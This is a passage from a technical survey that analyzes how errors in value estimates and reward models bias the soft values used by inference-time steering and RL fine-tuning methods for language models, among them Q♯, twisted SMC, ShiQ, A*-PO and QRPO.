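The second way, CD-Q, trains the network on its own predictions one token ahead instead of the final score. The target for an unfinished text $s$ is $\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)V_\theta(s+a)$, and the real reward is used only when the text ends. Despite its name, CD-Q doesn't inherit Q-learning's overestimation, because its target is an average with fixed weights rather than a maximum. If the network's prediction is 0.2 too high for one token and 0.2 too low for an equally likely one, the target stays the same. Systematic errors still pass from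 later texts to earlier ones, but the update doesn't add to them. Mudgal and colleagues suggest borrowing later improvements to deep Q-learning, many of which are combined in a program called Rainbow. One of these, double Q-learning, corrects the overestimation caused by taking a maximum, which CD-Q doesn't do.

*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) estimates the same mean value with TD(λ), which blends the final reward with the network's predictions at later points of the same response. At each decoding step, the method evaluates only the $k$ most likely tokens and assigns the average of their values to all the others. Blending and averaging are both linear, so neither turns zero-mean errors into a bias. The reference model also stays frozen, whereas a language model and its value network more commonly learn from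 each other, so that errors in one disturb the other.

Han and colleagues present their rule as the solution to the whole-response problem with a limit on the KL divergence. The two-branch example from Zhou and colleagues shows that this solution needs the soft value. Both methods' estimates are therefore too low compared with the soft value, and more data doesn't close the gap.

The blockwise version of Controlled Decoding takes a maximum over the estimated values of its K candidate continuations, but only at decoding time, so the resulting overestimate is never used in training. If all K candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate for the chosen one is too high by $1.03\sigma$ on average with K = 4 and by $2.25\sigma$ with K = 50.

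Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that exponential reweighting can amplify errors in value estimates. They prove that if no token's value is off by more than $\eta$, the steered probabilities differ from the correct ones by at most $\tanh(\eta/2\beta)$ in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of tokens. When $\eta=\beta$, this bound is 0.46. It is attainable, since tokens that should have a combined probability of 0.27 can end up with 0.73.

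Their alternative estimates the probability that the reference model will finish the text safely, which is again a mean value. It discards tokens below a threshold $c$ and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the rest. An error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. The filter is therefore less exposed to the bias when most values lie far from $c$, but among tokens close to $c$ it still keeps the overrated ones and discards the underrated ones.

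### Soft values through an average of exponentials

Replacing $r(y)$ with $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ in the regression turns a mean value into a soft value. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this for generative models in general, including language models, in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*. Their network $h$ learns the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over a partial text's continuations, and the value estimate is $\beta\log h$. They reject the mean value as a substitute because it would introduce "a source of constant error".

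With finite data, the final logarithm makes the soft value estimate too low, as it does for the rollout estimator. The paper's guarantees bound the size of the error but don't give its sign.

Reward errors instead bias the fitted soft value upward. If the errors are independent across continuations and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the bias is $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, even with unlimited data. For $\sigma=0.1$, this is 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.10 at $\beta=0.05$.

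The experiments don't test this upward error. Two of them used an exact rule as the reward. One of these used an 8-billion-parameter language model and gave a third of a point for each of three sentences that began with the required letter. The other was a toy problem in which the reference model reached the rewarded region about once in a thousand samples. In the toy problem, value errors kept the steered samples from matching $\pi^*$, and adding a best-of-3 step brought them close to it. This suggests that the steering was too weak, as it would be if the values of promising states were too low. Only the third experiment had an error-prone reward, which came from a learned reward model. For that experiment, Madhow and colleagues dropped the exponential and trained the network on the reward itself, rescaled for each prompt, so the network estimated a mean value instead of a soft value.

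The method takes its name from a second log of averaged exponentials, which sets the baseline $B$. To take a steered step, the program draws proposals from the reference model and accepts each with probability $e^{(\hat V-B)/\beta}$, where $B$ should lie above nearly all the values. Noise in the value estimates raises the baseline. This only adds computing time, because the program rejects more proposals but keeps the accepted ones in the right proportions. A baseline that is too low distorts the output, because the program accepts every proposal valued above it with certainty, however much their values differ. Estimating the baseline from a finite sample tends to lower it. The theory includes a safety margin, which Madhow and colleagues set to zero in their experiments.

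### Soft values from a learned reward distribution

Q♯ avoids regression on exponentials. Zhou and colleagues train a network to predict the whole distribution of rewards that the reference model would earn from a given point, using maximum likelihood. For answers that are right or wrong, the distribution reduces to one number, the probability $p$ of a correct answer. For other rewards the network can output a histogram. Only then does a formula convert the prediction into a soft value, which for right-or-wrong answers is

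$$\hat V=\beta\log\big(1-\hat p+\hat p\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

Training doesn't involve $\beta$, so the same network can serve any temperature.

The formula is concave in $\hat p$, so zero-mean errors in the predicted probability make the estimated soft value too low on average. At $\beta=0.1$, a text with $p=0.05$ has a soft value of 0.70, but if the network outputs 0.02 or 0.08 with equal chance, the estimate averages 0.68. If the reference model never succeeds from a text, however, the true soft value is 0 and $\hat p$ can err only upward. The curve is very steep near $\hat p=0$, so even $\hat p=0.001$ gives an estimate of 0.31.

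Errors in the reward have the same asymmetry. If an automatic checker accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, the mean value of the hopeless text rises from 0 to 0.01, while its soft value at $\beta=0.1$ rises from 0 to 0.54. If the checker instead rejects one right answer in a hundred, the soft value of the text with $p=0.05$ falls by only 0.001. A better-trained network doesn't help, because it would correctly predict the checker's verdicts, including the wrong ones. This sensitivity to false acceptances comes from the definition of the soft value, so a soft value fitted through exponentials has it too.

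The choice of training loss also matters. On validation problems, after one round of training, the maximum-likelihood version of Q♯ reached 82.3% on GSM8K and 67.4% on MATH, compared with 81.4% and 65.4% for a version trained with squared error. Zhou and colleagues expected maximum likelihood to do better because it uses the fact that the reward is either 0 or 1.

They also train the network on partial texts that steering produces, since it will receive such texts in use. In each round, the current steered model writes the first part of a response and the reference model writes the rest, so the target remains the reference model's reward distribution. A second round raised the two accuracies to 83.5% and 68.5%.

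### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo develops K partial texts in parallel. At each step the program extends every text by a token, computes a weight for each, and redraws K texts with probabilities proportional to the weights. Copies of high-weight texts often replace low-weight ones. Zhao and colleagues study a twisted version, in which the weights come from a learned function $\psi$, the "twist". The ideal twist of a partial text is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its continuations, so $\beta\log\psi$ estimates the soft value.

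Zhao and colleagues compare several ways of learning the twist, and these differ in their exposure. One is a form of soft Q-learning. Its target for $\log\psi(s)$ is

$$\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\psi(s+a).$$

In terms of values, this training target is a log-sum-exp of the network's own predictions, the operation that gave 0.217 instead of 0 in the two-token example. Zero-mean errors in the later predictions make the target for the earlier text too high on average, and the network is then trained to match it. Of the training targets used by these decoding methods, this one comes closest to reproducing the overestimation in Q-learning.

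Their own method, contrastive twist learning, has no such target. It raises the twist on partial texts from the ideal steered model $\pi^*$ and lowers it on partial texts that the current twist favors. If exact samples from $\pi^*$ are unavailable, the program generates K responses and uses $e^{r/\beta}$ to weight them toward $\pi^*$. With small K, the weighted sample stays too close to the model that generated it. If the reference model generated it, high-reward responses are too rare in the sample and the learned differences in value are too small. Another option is to train a classifier to predict whether the finished text will have a desired property. The classifier's target is a plain average, and a logarithm enters only if one converts the result into a soft value.

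Unlike ordinary token-by-token steering, the sampler can also undo errors in the twist. Suppose the reference model proposes the tokens and the twist overrates one partial text by a factor of $e$. That text then gets $e$ times too many copies. At the next step, each continuation's weight is the new twist divided by the old one. The inflated twist is now in the denominator, so it lowers those weights by a factor of $e$ and offsets the extra copies. The last step uses $e^{r/\beta}$ itself in place of a twist, so errors in the intermediate twists cancel as K grows. With few texts they may not cancel, because an underrated text that has been dropped can't return. Errors in the reward never cancel, since the reward defines the distribution the sampler approaches.

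The same weights also give an estimate of $\log Z$. Zhao and colleagues prove that this estimate is too low on average, as with simple rollouts. They also construct an estimate that is too high on average by including one exact sample from the target among the K texts, so the two bracket the true value. This upward error is deliberate and occurs even when every reward is exact.

### Mean rewards under a better model

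Another way to avoid the low mean value is to let a better model finish the text. *Transfer Q\** (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) uses a model already fine-tuned for the reward. At each step the program takes candidate tokens, ten in the experiments, and the aligned model completes the text once after each of them. The reward model gives each completion a score $r$. Each token's weight is its probability under the aligned model times $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a second temperature.

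The intended target is the aligned model's mean reward, which can exceed the soft value even when every score is correct. On the risky branch of the earlier example, at $\beta=0.1$, the ideal steered model earns 0.999 on average, while the soft value is 0.70 because it subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference model. Chakraborty and colleagues aim to maximize reward without that penalty, so by their standard the aligned model's mean reward is still an underestimate.

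Using one completion per token makes the value estimates very noisy. If the aligned model succeeds half the time after each of ten equally likely tokens, and the program picks the token with the highest score, its estimate will be 1 with probability 1,023/1,024, although the true mean is 0.5. Sampling error raises the chosen value, as in Q-learning, because the program averages each token's completions before taking the maximum. Sixteen completions per token would reduce the overestimate from about 0.5 to about 0.19.

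If the program draws a token at random in proportion to the weights, the noise from using single completions also pushes the method toward the aligned model's soft value, even though the method's stated target is a mean. This happens because a token's expected weight contains the average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ over the aligned model's completions, and that average defines a soft value at temperature $\alpha$.

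An indirect version is for a model aligned to a different reward $r_{\text{BL}}$. It multiplies each score by an importance weight proportional to $e^{(r-r_{\text{BL}})/\beta}$ to correct for the difference between the rewards. An overrated completion therefore gets both a higher score and a larger weight. If the errors are independent and normal and the weights have the correct normaliser, the mean is too high by $\sigma^2/\beta$, and sampling more completions doesn't remove this bias.

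*Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds its own better model in rounds. The method first samples several responses per prompt from the reference model and fits a value network to their rewards by squared error, as in CD-FUDGE. In each later round, the network steers the model, the steered model writes new responses, and the network trains on their rewards. The later version of the paper, *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), calls the method Iterative Value Refinement. It argues that values trained only on the reference model's texts are inaccurate because those texts cover too little of what a steered model might write.

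Retraining can correct the network's own errors. If the network overrates a partial text, steering makes the model produce that text more often, the rewards turn out lower than estimated, and the next round of training lowers the estimate. Retraining also moves the target from the reference model's mean reward toward the steered model's. On the risky branch, if one token decides success, a single round of retraining can raise the target from 0.05 to 0.999, past the soft value of 0.70.

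Errors in the reward model don't get the same correction. The steered model writes more of the responses that the reward model overrates, and the next round trains on their inflated scores. If the errors in the two-token example come from the reward model, the mean score averages 0 under the reference model but 0.381 under steering at $\beta=1$. The training target contains this excess from the second round onward, even though it never includes an exponential. The same can happen in Transfer Q* if the aligned model learned from the reward model that scores its completions.

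The 2025 paper is unclear about which model it reweights. Its equation always reweights the original model, but its algorithm replaces the base model with the steered one after each round. If the algorithm is followed, the reweightings multiply, so steering gets stronger every round even though the stated temperature stays the same. Q♯ has the reference model finish every training response, which avoids both the moving target and the selected reward errors.

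### Reward models applied to unfinished text

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, dispense with forecasts altogether. They apply a reward model for complete responses to the text so far plus one candidate token. Each of the $k$ most likely tokens gets the score

$$\mathrm{LM}(a\mid s)+w\,r(s+a),$$

where $\mathrm{LM}$ is the language model's output for the token and $w$ sets the strength of steering. The program takes the highest score or samples from a softmax of the scores. If $\mathrm{LM}$ is a log-probability and the softmax has temperature 1, this is the steering rule with $\beta=1/w$ and the reward of an unfinished text in place of its soft value.

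The score uses no rollouts, so it has no sampling error, but it can still be too high or too low. The reward model learned from pairs of complete responses and picked the preferred one in 74.58% of validation pairs, which doesn't show how well it predicts the outcome of half a sentence. It may score a promising opening too low because it is incomplete, or score an opening that leads nowhere too high because its tone is polite. These errors need not average to zero, so the formula for the upward bias doesn't determine the sign of the bias here, though selecting among candidates by score still favors the overrated ones.

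Khanov and colleagues found that average reward rose with the weight $w$ up to a point and then fell, and they suggest that a large weight may favor short-term rewards. They measured reward with the same model that guided the decoding, so the decline doesn't require a gap between proxy and true reward. Favoring partial texts with high scores was leading to complete texts with lower scores.

### The methods compared

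The error columns give the error in the value estimate relative to the method's own target, before the method chooses a token. Errors in the reward are assumed to be independent and to average zero.

| Method | Target | Sampling error | Score error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding, Value Augmented Sampling | Reference model's mean reward | None on average | None on average | Not exposed in training; target below the soft value |
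| Learnable Chernoff Baselines, as derived | Log of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ | Down | Up | Exposed to reward errors |
| Q♯ | Reward distribution, then its soft value | Down, except near $p=0$ | Up | Exposed to reward errors, above all false acceptances |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, contrastive | Twist that matches $\pi^*$ | Toward the model that wrote the samples | Up | Exposed to reward errors; large K cancels twist errors |
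| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, soft Q-learning | Log-sum-exp of the network's next-token values | None from summing over all tokens | Up | Exposed in training, even with exact rewards |
| Transfer Q*, direct | Aligned model's mean reward | None on average | Up if the aligned model learned from the same scores | Strongly exposed at the choice, with one rollout per token |
| Transfer Q*, indirect | Reweighted mean reward | None on average with exact weights | Up | Exposed through the weights and at the choice |
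| Iterative Value Refinement | Steered model's mean reward | None on average | Up from the second round | Corrects network errors but selects reward errors |
| ARGS | Reward model's score for the partial text | None | Either sign | Exposed at the choice; not a forecast |

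## Which training methods are exposed to it?

Training methods are most exposed to the upward bias when they compute each soft value from the network's own estimates for the next token. Few recent methods for language models do this. Most compare the model's probabilities with the reward of a complete response. Errors in the reward still bias the result, but these methods don't add new errors at every token.

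These methods change the model's weights. They start from the exact solution, rearranged as

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = r(y)-V^*(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $V^*(x)=\beta\log Z$. A training program can compute both models' probabilities for a response and look up its reward. Only $V^*(x)$ is missing, and the methods differ mainly in what they use in its place.

### Values copied from one token to the next

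Soft Q-learning estimates a value for every token. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated value of adding token $a$ to the text $s$. Training moves it toward

$$r(s,a)+\beta\log\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid s+a)\,e^{Q(s+a,a')/\beta},$$

where the reward $r(s,a)$ is usually zero until the last token. This is the target that made one version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo vulnerable.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that raising every input to a log-sum-exp by the same amount raises the output by exactly that amount, and that the output's error never exceeds the largest error among the inputs. So if the estimates for all possible next tokens are 0.2 too high, the value of the current text is also 0.2 too high. If only one token's estimate is wrong, the resulting error in the current text's value is smaller, roughly in proportion to that token's steered probability. In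 most reinforcement learning, a discount factor also shrinks errors at each step, but language-model training usually sets it to 1.

The bias can grow as value estimates are passed back from complete texts to the prompt. Consider an example with two choices in a row, each between two equally likely tokens, where all four complete texts are worth 0, the network's estimate for each is off by $\pm1$, and $\beta=1$. The targets for the two half-finished texts then average 0.217. If the network reproduces those targets exactly, the value of the prompt averages 0.340, the same as a single log-sum-exp over four noisy scores. Reproducing targets exactly therefore can't push the bias past 0.434, however long the text. But if the network also makes fresh errors of $\pm1$ on the half-finished texts, the prompt's value averages 0.526, and every further choice adds at least 0.217. In real text, many tokens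 are nearly certain and add almost nothing, so the growth depends on how often more than one token is plausible.

Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, brought soft Q-learning to text generation by treating the model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, as $Q$ values. They consider the copied target, in which a slowly updated copy of the network supplies the later values. They reject it as unstable because they worry that the network would learn from its own output while the real reward is zero at every token but the last. They don't discuss overestimation.

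Their replacement combines two losses. The first still uses the estimated value of the next text. The second sums the equation from the current token to the end of the response, so the intermediate values cancel and the final reward enters directly. The combination therefore reduces the copying but does not eliminate it.

Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), which Charlie Snell and colleagues presented in 2023, also copies values, but without a log-sum-exp. It trains $Q(s,a)$ toward the reward plus $V(s+a)$, and $V(s)$ toward an upper expectile of the $Q$ estimates for tokens in the training data. An expectile is the best prediction under a squared error that gives weight $\tau$ to values above the prediction and $1-\tau$ to values below it. It equals the mean at $\tau=0.5$ and approaches the maximum as $\tau$ approaches 1. In the two-token example, the expectile averages 0.20 at $\tau=0.7$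 and 0.40 at $\tau=0.9$, although both tokens are worth 0. ILQL is exposed to overestimation in the same way as soft Q-learning, but its twin value heads, a form of double estimator, counteract it.

### Losses that run to the end of the response

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, start from the copied target and take it apart. A slow copy of the network would mean holding a third large model in memory, so they do without one. They also measure every logit relative to the reference model's, so that the reference model already has zero loss when all rewards are zero. Finally, they add up the equation to the end of the response, because a final reward would otherwise move back by only about one token per update. For a reward on the whole response, the loss at each token position $t$ is

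$$\left(r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\ge t}\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\ge t}\mid s_t)}-V_\theta(s_t)\right)^2.$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $y_{\ge t}$ is the rest of the response, and $V_\theta(s_t)$ is $\beta$ times the log-sum-exp of the model's logits minus that of the reference model's logits. The formula uses no value estimates for later text, so errors cannot build up from one estimate to the next.

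Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM), introduced by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), uses a single squared error per response, covering the whole text from the prompt. The only value left in that error is $V_\theta(x)$, which is computed from the logits for the first token. Adding a constant to all of those logits changes $V_\theta(x)$ but none of the probabilities, so training can adjust this value almost freely.

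If the current model wrote the training responses and the rewards are exact, this learned value is too low on average until the model becomes optimal. With the model's probabilities held fixed, the value that minimizes the loss is the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. This average is the model's reward minus the penalty, and the highest possible score on that objective is $V^*$. Responses from a better model can push the learned value too high for a while.

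Errors in the reward work differently, because the overestimate builds up during training. In the two-token example at $\beta=1$, the learned value starts at 0 on average, since the untrained model favors neither token, and rises to 0.217 as training shifts probability to the overrated token. Running the loss to the end of the response prevents the network from adding its own errors, but the soft value of a faulty reward is still too high. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that ShiQ assumes a reliable reward model, "a condition rarely met in practice", and has no safeguard against a flawed one beyond the KL penalty.

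The TBRM experiments avoid the problem because a program checks the answers to mathematics problems. With four responses per prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with TBRM averaged 45.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for GRPO, a widely used method that scores each response against the average of its group. At the temperature used, 0.002, the soft value of a prompt that the reference model solves once in twenty attempts is 0.994, so $V^*$ hardly differs from the best possible reward.

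*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) builds on TBRM and credits the whole-response loss with avoiding the "double sampling problem". That problem arises when the same action can lead to different next situations. Kang shows that a target computed from one sampled outcome is right on average, but its squared error also includes the variance of the outcomes, and minimizing that changes the answer. As Yuan and colleagues' derivation makes clear, plain text generation avoids the problem because the chosen token determines the next text. The variance is therefore zero whether the loss covers one token or a thousand. The problem would return for an agent that calls a search engine.

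### One estimated value per prompt

A*-PO avoids learning the value during training by estimating it beforehand. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, first have the reference model write $N$ responses to each training prompt. Each response earns 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the rollout formula turns these rewards into an estimate $\hat V(x)$, which then stays fixed. In the second stage the current model writes one new response per prompt, and training reduces

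$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\big(r(y)-\hat V(x)\big)\right)^2.$$

The target for $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is therefore $(r-\hat V)/\beta$. If $\hat V$ is too high by $e$, the target drops by $e/\beta$ for every response to that prompt, right or wrong, and the implied probabilities sum to $e^{-e/\beta}$ instead of 1. If the reference model solves a prompt half the time and $\beta=0.2$, the correct targets give right answers a total probability of 0.993 and wrong ones 0.007. With $\hat V$ too high by 0.1, these become 0.602 and 0.004, and the missing 0.39 has to go to responses outside the training data. With $\hat V$ too low by 0.1, the targets sum to 1.65, which no model can match.

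The problem is less serious for A*-PO than it sounds, because the model trains on responses it has just written. The gradient of $\log\pi$ averages to zero over a model's own responses, so $\hat V$, which is the same for every response to a prompt, cancels out of the average update. The average update therefore raises the penalized objective whatever $\hat V$ is, and a wrong $\hat V$ only makes individual updates noisier. This protection weakens with each further update on the same batch, and it is absent when training on stored responses. A*-PO makes two updates per batch, so it stays close to the case where $\hat V$ cancels exactly.

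In their experiments Brantley and colleagues use $N=8$ and two different temperatures. The first, $\beta_1=1/2$, goes into the value estimate and keeps it smooth. The second, $\beta_2=0.001$, goes into the training loss and allows the model to move far from the reference model. $\hat V$ is thus not an estimate of the soft value for the problem that the second stage solves:

| Reference model's success rate | Soft value at β = 1/2 | Average estimate from 8 responses | Pass@8 | Soft value at β = 0.001 |
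|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.139 | 0.110 | 0.337 | 0.997 |
| 20% | 0.412 | 0.370 | 0.832 | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Pass@8 is the probability that at least one of eight responses is correct. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, the target for a correct response is $(1-0.717)/0.001$, or about 283. But the total probability of correct answers can at most double, which raises its log by only 0.69. Training can't come near such targets, so in practice $\hat V$ serves as a baseline, with responses that score above it gaining probability and the rest losing it.

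Brantley and colleagues varied $N$ from 1 to 32 with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MATH. As $N$ grew, the regression loss fell steadily and the training reward almost always rose, but accuracy on the 500-problem test set levelled off at about $N=8$. They suggest this is because the trained models end up between the reference model's pass@4 and pass@8, so a useful estimate has to reflect at least pass@4. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from another, which is that with exact rewards both the bias and the variance of the estimate shrink roughly as $1/N$, leaving little to gain after the first few responses.

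They also lowered $\beta_1$ from infinity, where $\hat V$ is the average reward, to 1/8, and reward and accuracy improved. They warn that going lower "may produce an overly optimistic estimate" that the model can't achieve, but they didn't test this. As $\beta_1$ goes to zero, $\hat V$ becomes the highest reward among the $N$ responses, and its average over many samples is pass@N. For a prompt with a 5% success rate and $N=8$, that is 0.337, which is optimistic for a model that gets one attempt. However, every reward in the calculation is correct, and the estimate is far below the soft value for such a small temperature, which is 0.997.

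Noisy scores cause a different kind of overestimation. For a prompt that the reference model never solves, the true value is 0, but a checker that accepts one wrong answer in a hundred will accept at least one of eight responses 7.7% of the time. The average estimate is then 0.023 at $\beta_1=1/2$ and rises to 0.077 as $\beta_1$ goes to zero. A large first temperature $\beta_1$ therefore limits the error from false acceptances. Brantley and colleagues used a rule-based checker, so they didn't need this argument for a large $\beta_1$.

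A*-PO can also drop prompts for which all $N$ responses are wrong. With $N=8$, this cut training time by 28% and gave the highest accuracy in that comparison. For hard prompts, however, it changes the sampling error from underestimation to overestimation, because it keeps only the prompts that the reference model happened to answer correctly at least once. At a 5% success rate, the filter drops about two-thirds of prompts, and the estimates for the rest average 0.327, well above the true value of 0.139.

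### Differences within a prompt

Instead of estimating the normaliser, a method can cancel it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) set out the algebra in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. Two responses to the same prompt share the same $V^*(x)$, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

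REBEL fits this equation directly by minimizing squared error. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses recorded preferences instead of numerical rewards. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response over another depends on the difference in their rewards, and fits the right-hand side of the equation to those preferences.

Neither method can get the normaliser wrong, but both still depend on the scores. If the score errors average to zero and the pair is chosen at random, the error in the score difference also averages to zero. Choosing the pair by score biases the difference. For example, if four equally good responses have scores with independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, and training uses the highest- and lowest-scored, the difference averages $2.06\sigma$ when it should be 0. With $\sigma=\beta$, a difference of that size makes REBEL's target multiply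 the reference model's probability ratio between the top- and bottom-scored responses by about eight.

Cancellation also removes the absolute level of reward, so training may push down one of two responses even when both are better than what the model usually writes. Matrenok and colleagues add that these methods often lower the probability of both responses, which shifts probability to text outside the training data. DPO also loses the size of the reward difference unless the preferences reflect it. Clavier and colleagues tested DPO on three options worth 2.5, 2 and 1, with simulated preferences that always favored the better option, and it converged to the wrong probabilities.

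### The average reward in place of the soft value

The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models in rounds, using the model at the start of each round, $\pi_t$, as the reference model. It replaced the soft value with a simpler substitute, the average reward of the sampled responses. This average is an unbiased estimate of the mean value, but the mean value is below the soft value, so the targets are too high and the probabilities they imply add up to more than 1.

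Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out where the compromise ends up. With unlimited data, the fitted model is the exact solution of a different problem:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)-\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $(\pi/\pi_t-1)^2$ over responses from $\pi_t$. It grows much faster than KL when a response's probability increases many times over, so it limits large increases. The constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For right-or-wrong rewards with success rate $p$, the weight on the $\chi^2$ term approaches $p(1-p)/2$ as $\beta$ goes to zero, so the new penalty remains even when the KL penalty is close to zero.

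If the model solves a prompt 10% of the time and $\beta=0.05$, one exact update would raise this to almost 100%, while the average-reward update raises it to 90%. The average-reward method is therefore slower, especially on hard prompts, and does not solve the original problem exactly.

In return, the average-reward version is more stable. With a success rate of 5%, $\beta=0.05$ and eight responses, the true $\log Z$ is 17.0. The sample estimate is 17.9 if one response is correct, but 0 if none is, which happens two times in three. In the same two cases, the average reward divided by $\beta$ is 2.5 or 0, so it varies much less. Xu and colleagues found that the average-reward version trained more stably on mathematics problems and outperformed GRPO. The difference matters because such systems often train on batches generated by an older version of the model, where an error in the normaliser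 no longer cancels.

### A reward with a known normaliser

Matrenok and colleagues keep the exact equation for single responses and change the reward so that they can calculate $Z$. Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its rank: the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If the original rewards are continuous, the ranks of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. The normaliser is then

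$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right).$$

At $\beta=0.1$ this gives every prompt a soft value of 0.77. The program must estimate the ranks from a sample of reference responses, but a rank is a proportion, so sampling doesn't bias it.

For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, estimating $Z$ at $\beta=0.1$ would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Brantley and colleagues can use just eight because their rewards are only 0 or 1. With a success rate of $p$, the variance of a weight is then at most $(1-p)/p$ times $Z^2$, so a few times $1/p$ samples are enough at any temperature. With unbounded rewards, extremely rare responses can dominate the average, so the difficulty of estimating $V^*$ depends heavily on the upper tail of the rewards.

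On a set of programming problems, QRPO raised the average share of tests passed by an 8-billion-parameter model from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL. That share was also the reward, which Matrenok and colleagues treat as continuous. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, many responses tie and the formula fails. At a 5% success rate, every wrong answer has rank 0.95 and every right one rank 1, so the soft value at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.95, not the 0.77 the formula gives. For such rewards, Matrenok and colleagues compute the normaliser from the few possible ranks.

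QRPO's ranking also discards the size of the differences between rewards, although a further transformation of the ranks can give them a chosen distribution. Errors in the scores can't inflate the normaliser, because the ranks stay evenly spread however noisy the scores are. But if all responses to a prompt are equally good and their scores differ only by tiny errors, ranking stretches those errors over the whole range from 0 to 1. At $\beta=0.1$ the optimal model would then give 63% of its probability to the tenth of responses with the largest upward errors. With the original rewards, errors much smaller than $\beta$ would have left the model almost unchanged.

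## When does an inflated value change what the model writes?

An inflated value changes the text only when the inflation differs between candidate tokens for the same position. If a value network rates every possible next token 0.3 too high, the steered model writes what it would have written with correct values.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The steering rule multiplies each token's reference probability by $e^{V/\beta}$ and then divides by the sum of these products over all tokens. Adding a constant $c$ to every value multiplies each product and their sum by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the factor cancels in the division. The value of the current text comes out too high by $c$, but the token probabilities do not change, however large $c$ is.

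Many ordinary faults are harmless because they raise the values of all candidate next tokens equally, which leaves the choice between them the same. For example, a reward model may overrate every answer on a certain topic, or a value network may overestimate success on hard problems. A shared error can matter, however, when a program compares values with a fixed number. The safety filter of Einbinder and colleagues keeps tokens whose estimated value is above a threshold, so overestimating every value by 0.3 could let unsafe tokens through.

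An inflated value changes what the model writes when the inflation differs between possible next tokens, since equal inflation cancels. Independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ in the scores of a text's continuations raise its soft value by about $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, given enough rollouts. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that two tokens, A and B, are equally likely and equally good. If the score errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 after A and 0.1 after B, A's value rises by 0.45 and B's by only 0.05. With normally distributed errors, steering then makes A about 55 times as likely as B. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't favor A's continuations on average, because it is less reliable on them, as it might be on text unlike its training data.

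Even when all tokens have equally noisy estimates, steering still favors the overrated ones.

### What the program reports and what it gets

How much do these random errors cost? Let $V_a$ be the true soft value after token $a$, $\varepsilon_a$ the error in its estimate, $p_a$ the correct steered probability and $q_a$ the probability the program actually uses. The program reports the log-sum-exp of its estimates, $\hat V$. What it achieves is the true value of its choices minus the usual penalty,

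$$J(q)=\sum_a q_aV_a-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

assuming that steering is correct after this token.

Since $q$ is the optimal choice for the estimated values, $\hat V$ equals the same expression with $V_a+\varepsilon_a$ in place of $V_a$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\hat V-J(q)=\sum_a q_a\varepsilon_a.$$

The gap between the estimated value and the value achieved is therefore the average error in the estimates for the tokens the program chooses. The proof that $\pi^*$ is optimal gives a second exact relation, $V^*-J(q)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$.

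For small errors, $q_a\approx p_a\big(1+(\varepsilon_a-\bar\varepsilon)/\beta\big)$, where $\bar\varepsilon=\sum_a p_a\varepsilon_a$ is the shared part of the error. Write $S=\sum_a p_a(\varepsilon_a-\bar\varepsilon)^2$ for the spread that remains. Putting the approximation into the two relations gives

$$\hat V-J(q)\approx\bar\varepsilon+\frac{S}{\beta},\qquad V^*-J(q)\approx\frac{S}{2\beta}.$$

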